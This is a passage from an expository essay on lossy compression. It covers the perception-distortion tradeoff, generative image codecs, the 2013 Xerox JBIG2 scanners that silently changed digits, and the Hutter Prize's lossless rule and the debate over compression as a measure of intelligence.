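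*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced LPIPS and a large new collection of human judgements of similarity. Measures based on network features matched those judgements much more closely than all earlier measures, including SSIM. This advantage held across different network designs and for networks trained without labelled images, which suggests that useful descriptions of photographs tend to resemble human ones.

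This is good evidence that the features contain information that pixel errors lack. It is weaker evidence that LPIPS would rank two new codecs correctly, since a measure fitted to some kinds of damage can misjudge kinds that the test images did not include. LPIPS is also harder to inspect than SSIM. An engineer can work out from the formula why noise in a clear sky lowers the SSIM score, but an LPIPS score depends on a very large number of trained weights.

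### Accuracy against realism

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that a sufficiently good distortion measure does not, in general, guarantee good-looking pictures, contrary to what researchers seeking better formulas had assumed. They distinguish distortion, which compares a copy with its original, from perceptual quality, which depends only on whether the copy looks like a real photograph, whatever its subject.

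To define the second property, they imagine an observer who sees one image and has to say whether it is real or the output of an algorithm. If real images and outputs are equally common, the best possible observer is right with probability

½ + ½ d(p, q)

where p is the probability distribution of real images, q is the distribution of the algorithm's outputs, and d is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Perfect perceptual quality means that the two distributions are the same, so the observer can do no better than toss a coin. Blau and Michaeli allow other distances as well, and say that researchers are still investigating which of them best matches human perception.

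Realism by this definition does not require accuracy. A decoder that ignored the file and displayed a random real photograph would have perfect perceptual quality. Minimizing squared error can also make an image less realistic when the decoder is uncertain. Suppose a compressed file leaves it equally likely that a pixel belongs to a dark strand of hair, with brightness 0, or to the lighter gap beside it, with brightness 100. The average, 50, minimizes the expected squared error, and the error is 2,500 in either case. A decoder that outputs the average throughout turns the hair into a smooth grey patch, unlike any real photograph of hair.

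A fixed penalty for any output that differs from the original rules out averaging, because the best output is then the single most probable image. Blau and Michaeli tried this on noisy pictures of handwritten digits, in a collection with one blank image for every ten digits. As the noise increased, the most probable image was more and more often a blank. The blanks are all identical, but every handwritten digit is slightly different, so any particular image of a digit is rare. The empty fault log was the best record under error counting for much the same reason.

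Their theorems extend the point to other distortion measures. A measure may produce realistic outputs in one setting, but if it has a unique best output for each damaged image, arbitrarily small changes in the probabilities can make the outputs unrealistic. If several outputs tie for best, at least one way of choosing among them gives unrealistic results. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) concludes that whichever distortion measure a codec minimises, it will leave artefacts in some data unless the file permits an exact reconstruction. A tighter limit on distortion also leaves fewer decoders to choose from, so the best achievable realism cannot improve.

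### The price of perfect realism

For squared error, Blau and Michaeli also proved that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error. The hair example shows why. If the decoder picks 0 or 100 at random instead of outputting 50, it is exactly right half the time and off by 100 the rest, when the squared error is 10,000. The average squared error is 5,000, twice that of the grey patch, but the picture now contains strands and gaps in the right proportions.

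The general proof works the same way. A compressed file could have come from many originals, each with some probability, and the decoder picks one at random according to those probabilities. Given the file, its choice and the true original are therefore independent draws from the same distribution. The expected squared difference between each draw and the mean of that distribution is, averaged over files, the minimum squared error. Because the draws are independent, these errors add, so the expected squared error between the output and the original is twice the minimum. Over many files, the outputs have exactly the distribution of real images.

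Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution algorithms, which enlarge small photographs and must estimate the missing detail. Those with the best automatic scores for realism had about twice the squared error of the most accurate ones. None of the 16 had both the best realism score and the lowest distortion, whether distortion was measured by squared error, SSIM or a comparison of neural-network features.

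The comparison also shows that SSIM's good agreement with human viewers doesn't always hold. Among poor methods, a better distortion score tends to go with a better-looking picture, but near the limit the relation reverses. SRGAN, an algorithm whose pictures people had rated superb in an earlier test, scored poorly on every distortion measure in the study.

### Adding the bit rate

Super-resolution starts from damage that has already happened, whereas a codec can choose what to keep. Matsumoto's *Introducing the Perception-Distortion Tradeoff into the Rate-Distortion Theory of General Information Sources* (2018) gave an early definition of the three-way trade-off between rate, distortion and realism. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, worked out its main properties. They add one condition to Shannon's formula:

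R(D,P) = min I(X;X̂), where the expected distortion is at most D and the distance between the distributions of X and X̂ is at most P

This is the ordinary rate-distortion function when P has no limit, and P = 0 requires the outputs to be statistically indistinguishable from the source. Adding the constraint on P cannot lower the minimum rate, and Blau and Michaeli show that, under mild assumptions, it raises the rate for at least some values of D. The increase is largest at low rates and vanishes at zero distortion, since an exact copy is also realistic.

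The case of a biased coin has an exact solution, and the formula applies to the machine's fault log. An empty log needs no stored bits and gets only 1% of entries wrong, but it isn't realistic, because real logs contain faults. To be realistic without any stored bits, a log has to mark 1% of the readings as faults at random. It then gets 1.98% of entries wrong, and 99% of the faults it reports never happened.

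The doubling rule also holds for squared error. The rate needed for perfect realism at distortion D is at most the ordinary rate at distortion D/2. For Gaussian quantities, halving the squared error takes half a bit, so perfect realism adds at most half a bit per item. In the earlier example of heights, one bit per person can hold the typical error to 4 cm, and the rule guarantees perfect realism at the same rate with an error of at most 5.7 cm. The actual error is about 4.1 cm. The most accurate guesses cluster too closely around the average, and the decoder can correct this by spreading them out instead of drawing new heights at random. Gaussian heights are an unusually favourable case because restoring their spread is enough to make them realistic, while a photograph also needs plausible edges and textures.

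Blau and Michaeli tested the theory by training 98 encoder-decoder pairs on images of handwritten digits. They rewarded some only for low squared error and others also for realism. To measure realism they used a generative adversarial network, in which a second network learns to tell real digits from decoded ones while the decoder learns to make that harder. The researchers had to choose a single weight to balance the two goals.

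At 2 bits per image there are only four possible files, so the decoder trained for accuracy alone produced four blurred shapes. The decoder trained for realism used random noise to produce a different clean digit every time, and most of them were not the digit in the original. Two bits cannot distinguish ten digits, so neither decoder had enough information to reliably identify the original. Unlike a blur, a clean 3 in place of an 8 misleads the reader, just as a clear but wrong word from a speech codec misleads a listener.

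Adding a comparison of network features to the distortion measure made the accurate decoder's pictures look somewhat better, but the trade-off remained. A survey of earlier codecs showed the same pattern. At very low rates, codecs that used SSIM and similar measures did not show high perceptual quality, whereas codecs trained for realism did, but with substantially more distortion.

### Learned codecs and the missing formula

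Many recent image codecs replace JPEG's fixed patterns with trained networks, as neural speech codecs do for sound. Developers train the encoder and decoder together on many photographs, using the distortion criterion as the score to improve. JPEG lists the relative tolerance for each pattern in a table, but anyone studying a learned codec has to infer its tolerances from how the networks behave.

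JPEG AI, published in 2025, is the first international standard for image coding built on this approach. Its developers intend the files for both human viewing and machine analysis, which may not need the same detail. A learned codec does not have to be generative. Training that rewards only accuracy pushes the decoder towards averages. Training a generative codec also rewards realism, using adversarial networks or newer methods such as diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images.

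In theory, a generative codec should be expected to invent details that the file does not determine, such as a pattern of freckles or the lettering on a distant sign. The realism term favours a plausible version, whether or not it is correct. This may be what the owner of a holiday picture wants. But a doctor looking for a small lesion needs the grey blur, or more bits, and Blau and Michaeli name medical imaging as a field where accuracy matters most. The experiment with handwritten digits demonstrates substitution only at an extreme bit rate and on very simple images, so it doesn't establish how often a codec for ordinary photographs would change a face. Substitution also doesn't require a neural network, since some scanners have altered printed digits.

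Researchers are still looking for a formula that predicts how viewers will rate an image's quality. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) cites the JPEG committee's final call for proposals on objective image quality assessment, issued in April 2025. Researchers also continue to ask people to rate images, as in *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025), and to build larger collections of test material, such as *JPEG AIC2026* (2026). According to *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026), measuring quality reliably without the original for comparison is a longstanding challenge, and many traditional attempts had only limited success.

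Photographs count as an easy case for lossy compression because a designer can show viewers a copy and find out whether it is good enough. No single formula has replaced viewers' judgments. The designer also has to decide what to ask, because viewers may choose one codec's copy when asked which is closer to the original and another's when asked which looks like a real photograph. Someone who has only the copy can answer only the second question.

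## Scanned documents: the Xerox copiers that changed numbers

In July 2013, staff at a German construction company scanned a floor plan on a Xerox WorkCentre, an office machine that scans, copies and prints, and then printed the file. The original plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. The copy gave all three as 14.13, and the wrong figures were perfectly legible. Ted Chiang retells the case in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), an essay for *The New Yorker*.

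### From the floor plan to the patch

The company contacted David Kriesel, a computer scientist. Kriesel explains in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that the fault was noticed only because the copy gave one room an area of about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it only 14. He scanned the plan again on two models. A WorkCentre 7535 made the same mistakes every time, and a 7556 produced different wrong numbers on each of three runs. He had switched off text recognition, so the machines should have been storing only a picture of the page.

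A table of costs, scanned some weeks earlier, turned out to have an 85 where the original had a 65. Costs in such tables usually rise from line to line, and the 85 was out of order. Readers of Kriesel's blog then noticed that a 60 in the same table had become an 80.

To reproduce the fault, Kriesel printed columns of numbers in 7-point Arial and scanned them. He ran text recognition on the scans to find differences from the original, then checked them by eye because recognition software also makes mistakes. Many sixes had become eights, often surrounded by correct sixes. The false eights had the dent on the left side that a printed 8 has and a 6 lacks, so they were not smudged sixes.

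Kriesel reported the problem to Xerox on 25 July. Support staff did not know that it could happen, though some reproduced it on their own machines. After about a week without a solution, he published his findings, and people around the world wrote to tell him they had the same problem. On 6 August a reader found a warning in the machine's settings menu that "character substitution errors may occur with some originals" at the "normal" quality setting. Francis Tse, a principal engineer at Xerox, repeated the warning in the company's first statement. Xerox had therefore known of the risk, at least for that setting. The setting names were misleading, because "normal" compressed the most and the factory default was "higher". The "highest" setting compressed the least.

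The next day Rick Dastin, a Xerox vice-president, assured customers in *Update on Scanning Issue* that they would not see the problem at the factory settings. He also promised a patch to disable the strongest compression. Two days later, in *Xerox investigating latest mangling test findings*, Kriesel reported wrong numbers from a WorkCentre 7545 on the "higher" setting at 300 dots per inch, well above the 200 that Xerox specified. Xerox repeated the test and also got wrong numbers. Kriesel then tried the remaining setting and reported, in *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545*, that the three settings produced files of 21, 34 and 67 kilobytes, all with wrong numbers. On 11 August Dastin acknowledged that a software bug left some risk of substitution even at the default and highest settings.

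The bug was eight years old. Xerox (2013) listed more than a dozen affected product families in its WorkCentre and ColorQube ranges, and Kriesel, citing data from resellers, estimated that hundreds of thousands of machines were affected. Xerox said that the fault affected only scanning to a digital file, because photocopying, printing and traditional fax did not use the same compression. It also said that the problem arose with "stress documents", which had small type, stray specks or poor legibility, often from repeated scanning. Kriesel replied that it also affected small but perfectly readable characters.

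Xerox's *Scanning Software Patches Ready* (2013) records the first patches on 22 August and the last on 10 October. The patch went further than the one Dastin had first promised. Kriesel tried an early version and reported in *Xerox patch pretested* that it removed pattern matching, the technique responsible, from all three settings and made files slightly larger. Xerox had no central list of customers, so nobody could say how many machines remained unpatched.

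### How JBIG2 reuses shapes

The affected machines saved scanned pages in JBIG2, a standard format for images whose pixels are either black or white. A page of text contains the same letters many times, so an encoder can save space by storing each shape once. *Coding of Two-Level Pictures by Pattern Matching and Substitution* (1983), from Bell Laboratories, gives an early account of the idea.

The encoder cuts the page into small patches, often one per character, and compares each patch with the shapes it has already stored. If one is close enough, the encoder saves only a reference with the shape's number and the patch's position on the page. If none is close enough, it stores the patch as a new shape. The decoder rebuilds the page by pasting a copy of the referenced shape at each position. On an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch, a patch 20 pixels wide and 30 high takes 600 bits to store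 directly, at one bit per pixel. A reference to one of 100 shapes takes 31 bits, 7 for the shape's number and 24 for the patch's position.

The copy's accuracy depends on how the encoder defines "close enough". Suppose it accepts a match between two patches when no more than 5% of their pixels differ. In some typefaces, a 6 and an 8 differ mainly in the short stroke that closes the upper loop. If that stroke covers 15 of the patch's 600 pixels, the difference is only 2.5%, so the encoder can save the 6 as a reference to a stored 8, and the decoder will paste in a clean 8.

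These figures are invented. Kriesel could not see Xerox's source code, and its matching rule may have been more elaborate. But there is good evidence that the machines reused shapes. When Kriesel enlarged a faulty scan, whole groups of digits appeared identical, pixel for pixel. Printing and scanning leave small marks, so separate images of the same digit should have differed slightly. On the floor plan, the machine apparently reused patches containing more than one digit, since 17.42 and 14.13 differ in three places.

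Soft pattern matching avoids such errors. The encoder uses a similar stored shape as a guide to the new patch, but it also records how the two differ, so the decoder can restore the original pixels. In *Text Image Compression Using Soft Pattern Matching*, Howard (1997) reported lossless compression about 20% better than the earlier JBIG standard. Kriesel concluded that the Xerox machines seemed to lack this correction. He also stressed that JBIG2, like MP3, leaves the encoding to the manufacturer.

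### What a wrong pixel costs

Counting wrong pixels amounts to using Hamming distortion, the measure the theory uses for coin flips. An A4 page at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels, so a changed digit that makes 15 of them wrong affects fewer than two in a million. A speck of dust of the same size would count equally, although only the changed digit could lead a builder to order the wrong amount of flooring.

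A wrong digit is also harder to catch than a wrong letter. Kurt Pfeifle, commenting on Dastin's post, pointed out that the surrounding sentence usually exposes a wrong letter, while numbers often have no such context. A wrong letter also tends to produce a misspelt word, whereas changing 65 to 85 still leaves a valid number. The errors in the floor plan and the cost table were easier to catch because those numbers had to agree with something else on the page.

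Dastin defended the small-file setting in his reply to Pfeifle. He wrote that it was meant for customers who store large quantities of low-quality images for visual reference or send scans from remote places over slow connections, and that substituted characters were not an issue for them. He expected customers with important numerical documents to use the default or a higher quality. This criterion is coherent, since a clerk looking for a particular form may only need to recognise its layout. But the scanner applied the same matching to every page, whoever was going to read it, and the name "normal" hardly suggested that the setting was meant for people who did not need the numbers. Because of the bug, the same errors could also occur at the other settings.

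### Visible and silent loss

A blurred scan also loses information, but the loss is visible. In *Possible workaround for character substitutions in xerox machines*, Kriesel describes a reader who switched a ColorQube 9203 from "normal" to a higher quality. The scans became harder to read, with some characters illegible, but substitutions fell drastically. Kriesel saw the same effect on a WorkCentre 7535. He considered the worse-looking page an improvement because a user who finds an illegible character will scan the page again. After the patch, low resolution and strong compression still produced an ugly page, but each digit came from the right place on the original.

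Loss is visible if someone who has only the copy can tell that information is missing, and silent otherwise. Chiang makes the same distinction in his essay.

Logarithmic loss can measure the difference between a blurred digit and a wrong one. If a digit is so blurred that the reader considers 6 and 8 equally likely, the loss is one bit, whichever is correct. If the original was a 6 but the copy shows a crisp 8, the reader may give 6 only one chance in a thousand, and the loss is then about ten bits. Only the blurred copy gives the reader a reason to check the original.

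The bug probably survived for eight years partly because the altered invoices were still readable, so customers had no reason to complain. Even a deliberate check for errors can mislead. In August 2013 a customer commented on Xerox's announcement that his patched machine was still changing numbers. A Xerox manager examined the test scans with him and reported that they had agreed there were no substitutions after the patch.

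### A bad threshold or a bad criterion?

One could reply that the Xerox engineers accepted matches too readily. PDF Tools' *Is JBIG2 soon banned?*, an article from a software vendor, explains that most encoders have a setting for how similar two shapes must be to count as a match, and that a 6 may become an 8 when the required quality is too low. Kriesel also attributed the errors to a wrong encoding parameter, not to JBIG2 itself. This is a good reply for the copiers' default and highest settings, where a bug caused the substitutions.

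It is less convincing for pattern matching that counts differing pixels. In the example, lowering the tolerance from 5% to 2% would keep the 6 and the 8 apart. But two printed sixes also differ, because ink spreads and the scanner samples their edges at slightly different points. Suppose two of them differ in 24 pixels, or 4%. Any tolerance high enough to match these sixes will also match the 6 with the 8. A tolerance below 2.5% prevents the error, but the encoder then has to store the second 6 as a new shape, which loses much of the saving. Changing the threshold can't solve this, because the 8 differs from the first 6 in fewer pixels than the second 6 does.

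A better criterion would consider where the differing pixels are as well as how many there are. Twenty-four scattered around the edges are probably noise, while 15 together may be a stroke. The criterion would also penalize a false match more than a missed one, because a false match changes the text, while a missed match only adds an extra shape and makes the file slightly larger. In the documentation of Leptonica (2008), a free image-processing library, the developers accept that their program will sometimes store several versions of one character, as long as it never puts two different characters in the same class.

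Other developers have given up lossy matching. OCRmyPDF, a free program for making scans searchable, used to offer it. An older edition of its documentation page *Installing the JBIG2 encoder* called it a "potentially dangerous feature" and told users not to use it for archives, for documents whose originals would be unavailable, or where numbers mattered. According to the current edition, the developers removed the feature because it risked confusing characters such as 6 and 8, and the program now uses only lossless JBIG2.

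### Rules for replacing paper originals

The risk is greatest when an organisation destroys the paper after scanning it. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a technical guideline on this practice, known as replacement scanning. Johnson (2015) reports in *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content* that BSI prohibited both pattern matching with substitution and soft pattern matching from 16 March 2015. The Swiss coordinating agency for preserving electronic records had recently adopted a similar requirement.

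In the 2017 edition, BSI accepted both lossless and lossy compression in general, so a slightly blurred scan could still be acceptable. However, it prohibited symbol coding, the JBIG2 term for storing and reusing shapes (BSI, 2017). BSI argued that inaccurate or faulty symbol coding can change a document's meaning by exchanging characters. It also argued that even a correct implementation cannot provide the necessary legal certainty, because nobody can reliably determine whether the copy matches the original in image and content. BSI has since issued newer editions, the latest in December 2024.

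BSI also required a quality check before anyone destroyed the paper. For large volumes of documents with ordinary protection needs, staff could inspect regular samples by eye. This should catch missing pages and illegible text, but someone checking only whether the figures were readable would have passed the altered floor plan.

BSI's guideline is only a recommendation unless a law makes it binding. German federal authorities may replace paper with scans if they use state-of-the-art methods and the scan matches the paper in image and content. The German Federal Archives (Bundesarchiv) note that the guideline can count as the state of the art. Kriesel, in what he called an amateur legal assessment, thought that scans made with lossy symbol coding had no evidential value wherever the machine had reused a patch. He reasoned that nobody could prove what had been on the paper there, even if every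 character happened to be right.

The prohibition was broader than necessary to prevent the Xerox fault, because it included soft pattern matching, which reproduces every pixel when used losslessly. But it was easier to enforce than a rule about thresholds, since an auditor could check which method a scanner used without estimating how often that method would change a digit.

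## An encyclopaedia: why the Hutter Prize forbids loss

The Hutter Prize, a text compression contest, requires programs to reproduce the original text exactly, so its organisers don't have to decide which errors matter. Since 2006 Marcus Hutter, an artificial intelligence researcher, has paid people who can store part of the English Wikipedia in less space than the previous winner. He regards small files as a sign of intelligent software. The organisers considered allowing loss but rejected it.

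The text is enwik9, which Mahoney (2006) identifies in *About the Test Data* as the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia as it stood on 3 March 2006. ZIP compresses it to about 300 megabytes. In June 2026, the record listed on the Hutter Prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, was 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with fx2-cmix, and later entries such as *cmix-obias* build on their work. An entry that beats the record by x% wins x% of €500,000, provided the improvement is at least 1%. The organisers have paid out €29,945 so far.

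The total includes the compressed text and the programs that pack and unpack it. Otherwise an entrant could submit an empty archive and a one-gigabyte decompressor that prints enwik9. The Hutter Prize rules also limit each program to 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours on the organisers' test machine, without a graphics processor.

### From prediction to file size

Hutter connects file size with intelligence because good compression requires good prediction. An outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a program saves space whenever it gives a high probability to what comes next. Most strong compressors use arithmetic coding to turn predictions into a file. The coder assigns each possible text an interval between 0 and 1 whose width equals the text's probability, then stores a number inside the interval for the text being compressed. Wider intervals take fewer digits to locate,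 so the whole text takes about −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability the program gave it. This equals the sum of −log₂ p over the text's successive symbols.

Daniel Burfoot's LessWrong post *Significance of Compression Rate Method* (2010) gives the example of encoding the word that follows "John went to the liquor store and bought a bottle of". Suppose the word is "wine" and its length is already given. Without a model of English, each letter takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, so the word takes about 19. A dictionary of 4,000 four-letter words reduces this to about 12 bits. A program that has learned what people buy in liquor stores might give "wine" a probability of one in four, and the word would then take 2 bits.

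The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* makes the same point with a passage about web documents from which the organisers removed 12 words. A reader can fill some gaps by noticing repeated phrases and others by using grammar. One gap requires counting, because the missing word is "two" and the sentence then lists two types of reference. Someone who knows markup languages can fill nearly all the gaps. An encoder can therefore leave out more of the text for a reader who understands more.

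A program can also acquire this knowledge while it compresses the text. It predicts the next symbol, checks the prediction against the actual symbol and adjusts itself before predicting the one after. The decompressor makes the same predictions and adjustments as it recovers the text. An entrant can therefore use a neural network without storing what it has learned, because the learning program is short and the knowledge comes from enwik9.

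### The case against a lossy contest

Exact reconstruction requires encoding misspellings, but the organisers say that enwik9 contains few of them and that it is not always clear which ones are noise. For example, German keyboards swap the positions of y and z relative to English ones, so a typist used to one layout may confuse the letters when using the other. Such slips are probably more common in some kinds of article than in others. A compressor that detects this pattern will predict them better, and has learned something about who writes on which subjects. Correcting the spelling first would remove this evidence, and the organisers conclude that it is unclear how to set up a fair lossy contest. They add that keeping what looks like noise today lets people reconsider later.

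They also argue that the rule doesn't disadvantage contestants, because any lossy compressor can be made lossless. The compressor stores a cleaned-up text along with a list of corrections, and the decompressor uses the list to put the errors back. For typing errors, the list takes very little space. Suppose a text of a million words contains 100 misspellings. Each one needs about 20 bits for its position and perhaps 10 more for what the typist wrote, so the whole list takes 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes. The text itself would take several hundred thousand bytes even at the record rate of compression.

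The organisers end their case by claiming that "Lossless compression implies AI, but lossy compression doesn't." The second half is easy to defend because, without a distortion criterion, the best lossy compressor outputs nothing. A commenter on Burfoot's post gave a similar example from machine learning. A network trained only to make its internal activity as easy to compress as possible can do so by producing the same output for every input.

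The first half depends on how good the compression is. The organisers have in mind a program that predicts text as well as a person does, and it would be hard to deny that such a program understood something. The record holder, fx2-cmix, is not obviously far from that standard. Its total comes to 0.89 bits per byte, and the organisers cite Shannon's estimates that human text contains about 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information per character. The comparison is loose, because about a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links and formatting codes. But nobody considers fx2-cmix intelligent, which suggests that a program can get much of the way to predicting text as well as a person does without much that people would recognise as thought.

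### What the score rewards

The correction list is short for typing errors because the cleaned-up text is almost identical to the original. It becomes much longer if the lossy version preserves only the meaning. Suppose that it takes 40 bits to specify what a passage means and 60 more to specify which of the many equivalent wordings the author chose. Since the text determines its own meaning, the costs add up:

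H(text) = H(meaning) + H(text | meaning) = 40 + 60 = 100 bits

A lossy compressor that kept only the meaning would need 40 bits, and the list of corrections that restores the exact text would take the other 60. Adding the list makes the compression lossless, but the list is larger than the file it corrects.

This affects what the contest rewards. Encoding the meaning in 10% fewer bits reduces the total by 4 bits, or 4%, while a 10% saving on wording reduces it by 6%. Suppose one program needs 36 bits for the meaning and 62 for the wording, and a rival needs 42 and 54. The rival wins with a total of 96 bits to 98, although it is worse at the part that most readers care about.

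The organisers reply that the extra information needed for the exact text is small and the same for every contestant. It would be the same if writers chose among equivalent wordings at random, because no program could predict the choice. Every program would then need the same 60 bits to encode it, and the ranking would depend on meaning alone. But writers have habits, such as opening an encyclopaedia article with a stock phrase or preferring "commence" to "begin". Programs differ in how well they predict these habits, so the number of bits used for wording can decide the contest. Arguably, a sense of style is part of understanding a language, and a program with a better model of the subject will often predict both the meaning and the wording better. This is the best reason to expect the score to be informative, but the score still doesn't weight savings on meaning and wording as a reader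 would.

Some of the most important words add almost nothing to the compressed file. In a leaflet that says "Do not take with alcohol", a good program may give "not" a probability of 90%, so the word adds only 0.15 bits. The choice between "begin" and "commence" adds a full bit if the program gives each a probability of 50%. The score is the logarithmic loss on the whole text, and it counts bits regardless of what depends on them. A rule against loss removes the need to say which errors are tolerable, but anyone who uses the total as a measure of intelligence still assumes that bits encoding phrasing matter as much as bits encoding facts.

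The changes that won the current record fit this concern. The list in *fx2-cmix*, the program's code repository, includes natural language processing, but also a transformation of Wikipedia's formatting, a new way of handling the dictionary, and a revised order of articles. The order matters because a program that learns as it goes compresses better when similar articles are close together. These improvements are clever, but they would help little with any task other than storing Wikipedia. In the talk *The Hutter Prize* (2026), Fraser asked whether the best programs learn syntax, semantics or "just formatting", and suspected that recent entries fit this one file too closely. The rules permit such tuning, but the organisers expect it to matter less in the long run than learning general regularities from the text.

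### Is intelligence selective?

Critics of the lossless rule point out that people remember very little of what they read word for word. The organisers concede that human brains are probably lossy compressors, but reply that the contest is about rational intelligence and isn't meant to imitate a brain. However, any system with limited storage and time, not just a brain, has to choose what to keep, and a contest that requires programs to reproduce every character cannot test how well they choose.

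Burfoot's post led to an argument about this on LessWrong. He proposed that researchers in any field should write their theories as compression programs, run them on a large shared dataset and prefer the theory with the smallest total size, counting both the compressed data and the program. Compressing a year of video from a roadside camera would require theories of hubcaps and number plates, and compressing recordings from treetops would require a theory of birdsong. The proposal depends on what he called the Reusability Hypothesis, that the concepts useful in practice are also useful for compression. For example, the distinctions a bird-watcher uses to identify species should also help compress the treetop recordings.

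One commenter doubted that even a human-level explanation of a picture would help compress it losslessly. He wrote that funding research according to the proposal would produce a lot of work on data compression and not much on AI, at least for a few years. Burfoot agreed that the approach might fail at first on arbitrary images, but expected it to work on roadside video, where most of the variation comes from cars.

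Another commenter preferred to judge theories by lossy compression. He wrote that lossless scoring is objective, but that for any particular purpose we want to throw out whatever is irrelevant. He complained that counting corrections makes JPEG look like no compression at all. But he acknowledged that what is irrelevant depends on the purpose. An engineer debugging a camera, for example, doesn't want a JPEG, because JPEG removes the faint errors the engineer is looking for.

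In a lossless copy of a photograph, about 10 of the 12 bits per pixel would be corrections to a good JPEG. The other two hold everything visible. Compressing those two to half their size would save one bit per pixel, as would predicting a tenth of the invisible detail, much of which is noise from the camera's sensor.

A defender of lossless scoring suggested a compromise that would count against JPEG only the data needed to restore the picture to one that a person would not remember differently from the original. This would be a fair test for holiday pictures, but it replaces exact reconstruction with a distortion criterion based on human memory, so the lossless rule no longer determines what to keep.

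### Does better compression go with greater ability?

Researchers can test whether compression and ability go together by measuring both in the same language model. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues combined Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with an arithmetic coder and reduced enwik9 to 8.3% of its size, compared with 11.1% for the prize record. But the parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, so under the prize's rules the total would be 140 times the size of the original text. Part of this result may also come from memorisation, since Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. The organisers count the size of the program because it can store memorised text.

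The writer Gwern accepts the theory behind the prize but argues in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* that its resource limits have made it irrelevant in practice. Modern AI has improved through very large models trained on vast collections of text, and such models can't save enough space on a one-gigabyte test to offset their own size. If one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits on each byte of text, it needs about 800 terabytes of text to make up the difference. The organisers limit resources because they want to reward ideas instead of spending. One of their most successful contestants had to cycle for 20 minutes to reach a computer with 512 megabytes of memory. Gwern grants that the size rule is an elegant way to prevent cheating, but sees almost no influence from the prize on mainstream AI after 20 years.

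Gwern proposes a contest to predict future edits to Wikipedia. Entrants could not memorise these edits, so the score would not need to include the size of the model. Each entrant would also see the current champion's predictions and score only by improving on them. This would bring the contest closer to current research, though it would still measure performance in bits. He suggests a light filter to discard vandalism and obvious edit wars. Somebody would then have to decide which edits are noise, even though predicting edit wars would arguably take a good deal of knowledge about people.

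*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) provides the best-known evidence that compression tracks ability. Huang and colleagues compared some 30 public language models on 12 benchmarks and found that models needing fewer bits per character on fresh text had higher average scores. The relation was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95. This strongly supports Hutter's idea when programs differ greatly in ability, but it is less helpful for deciding which bits matter. Huang and colleagues matched the text to the ability they were testing, using program code for coding skill and mathematical papers for mathematics, so they had selected relevant material before measuring compression. Larger models with more training also tend to do better at both compression and benchmarks, and a correlation between models cannot show that saving more bits on formatting or phrasing would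 make any of them more capable.

Loss on text usually falls smoothly as models grow, but performance on individual tasks is less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed attempts to forecast larger models' task performance from the results of smaller ones, and found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. An average over a dozen benchmarks can hide such irregularities. Researchers have also worked mostly with English, and often with the same Wikipedia extracts. *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms* (Haddadi and Teahan, 2026) extends the comparison between language models and traditional compressors to other languages and to unstructured text.

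### Attempts at lossy text compression

Researchers have nevertheless built lossy compressors for text, each of which needed a distortion criterion that the Hutter Prize does not. In *Semantic and Generative Models for Lossy Text Compression* (1994), Witten and colleagues described several methods, including using a thesaurus to replace words with shorter synonyms. They identified the main challenge as finding a reliable way to judge how well the received text matches the original. Language models have since made the compression much easier, because a decoder can now write fluent prose from a few hints, but judging the match remains difficult.

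A second model can do the judging. *Semantic Compression With Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by having them shorten texts and then expand them again. It compared each result with the original by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other, and by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with related content receive similar lists. Similarity is measured by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. By this measure, the expanded texts stayed close to the originals even where the wording had changed, and GPT-3.5 did almost as well as GPT-4. Both models might preserve meaning well, or the measure might be too coarse to separate them, since a text with one wrong date is still about the same subject and will probably get almost the same embedding.

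*Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) describes a different procedure, in which the encoder deletes parts of the text and a language model restores them. The aim is to maximise a semantic fidelity score at a given rate of compression. The Hutter Prize's organisers jokingly do something similar in their FAQ, removing the vowels from a sentence that begins "Y cn ccmplsh lt wtht ndrstndng". Most readers can restore the sentence because it is predictable. A decoder is least able to restore whatever was surprising in the original, such as an unusual name or an exception to a rule. A language model will usually fill the gap with something plausible, so nothing shows that information was lost, as happened with the Xerox copiers.

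*SemanticZip* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) deals with this risk by separating the material beforehand. It turns text into short codes, some made of emoji, which a language model expands, and it scores the result by how many task-relevant commitments are recovered. Anything exact or critical to safety goes into a protected channel that the encoder may not alter, and only predictable, low-risk context goes through the lossy one. This would have kept the figures on the Xerox floor plans intact, but somebody has to know which statements are critical before compression starts. The tests covered only five cases, all written by Trukhina and Vashkelis, who say that a claim about general performance would need larger datasets annotated by other people.

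The measure closest to Shannon's table of penalties is the number of questions a summary leaves unanswered. Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, use a language model to break a document into assertions and write questions that each assertion answers. If a summary lets a reader answer k of the N questions, its distortion is N − k. Its rate is its length in words. They applied the method to summaries of 300 passages of about 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), with another language model answering the questions. Unlike a similarity score, the unanswered questions show which facts a summary has lost.

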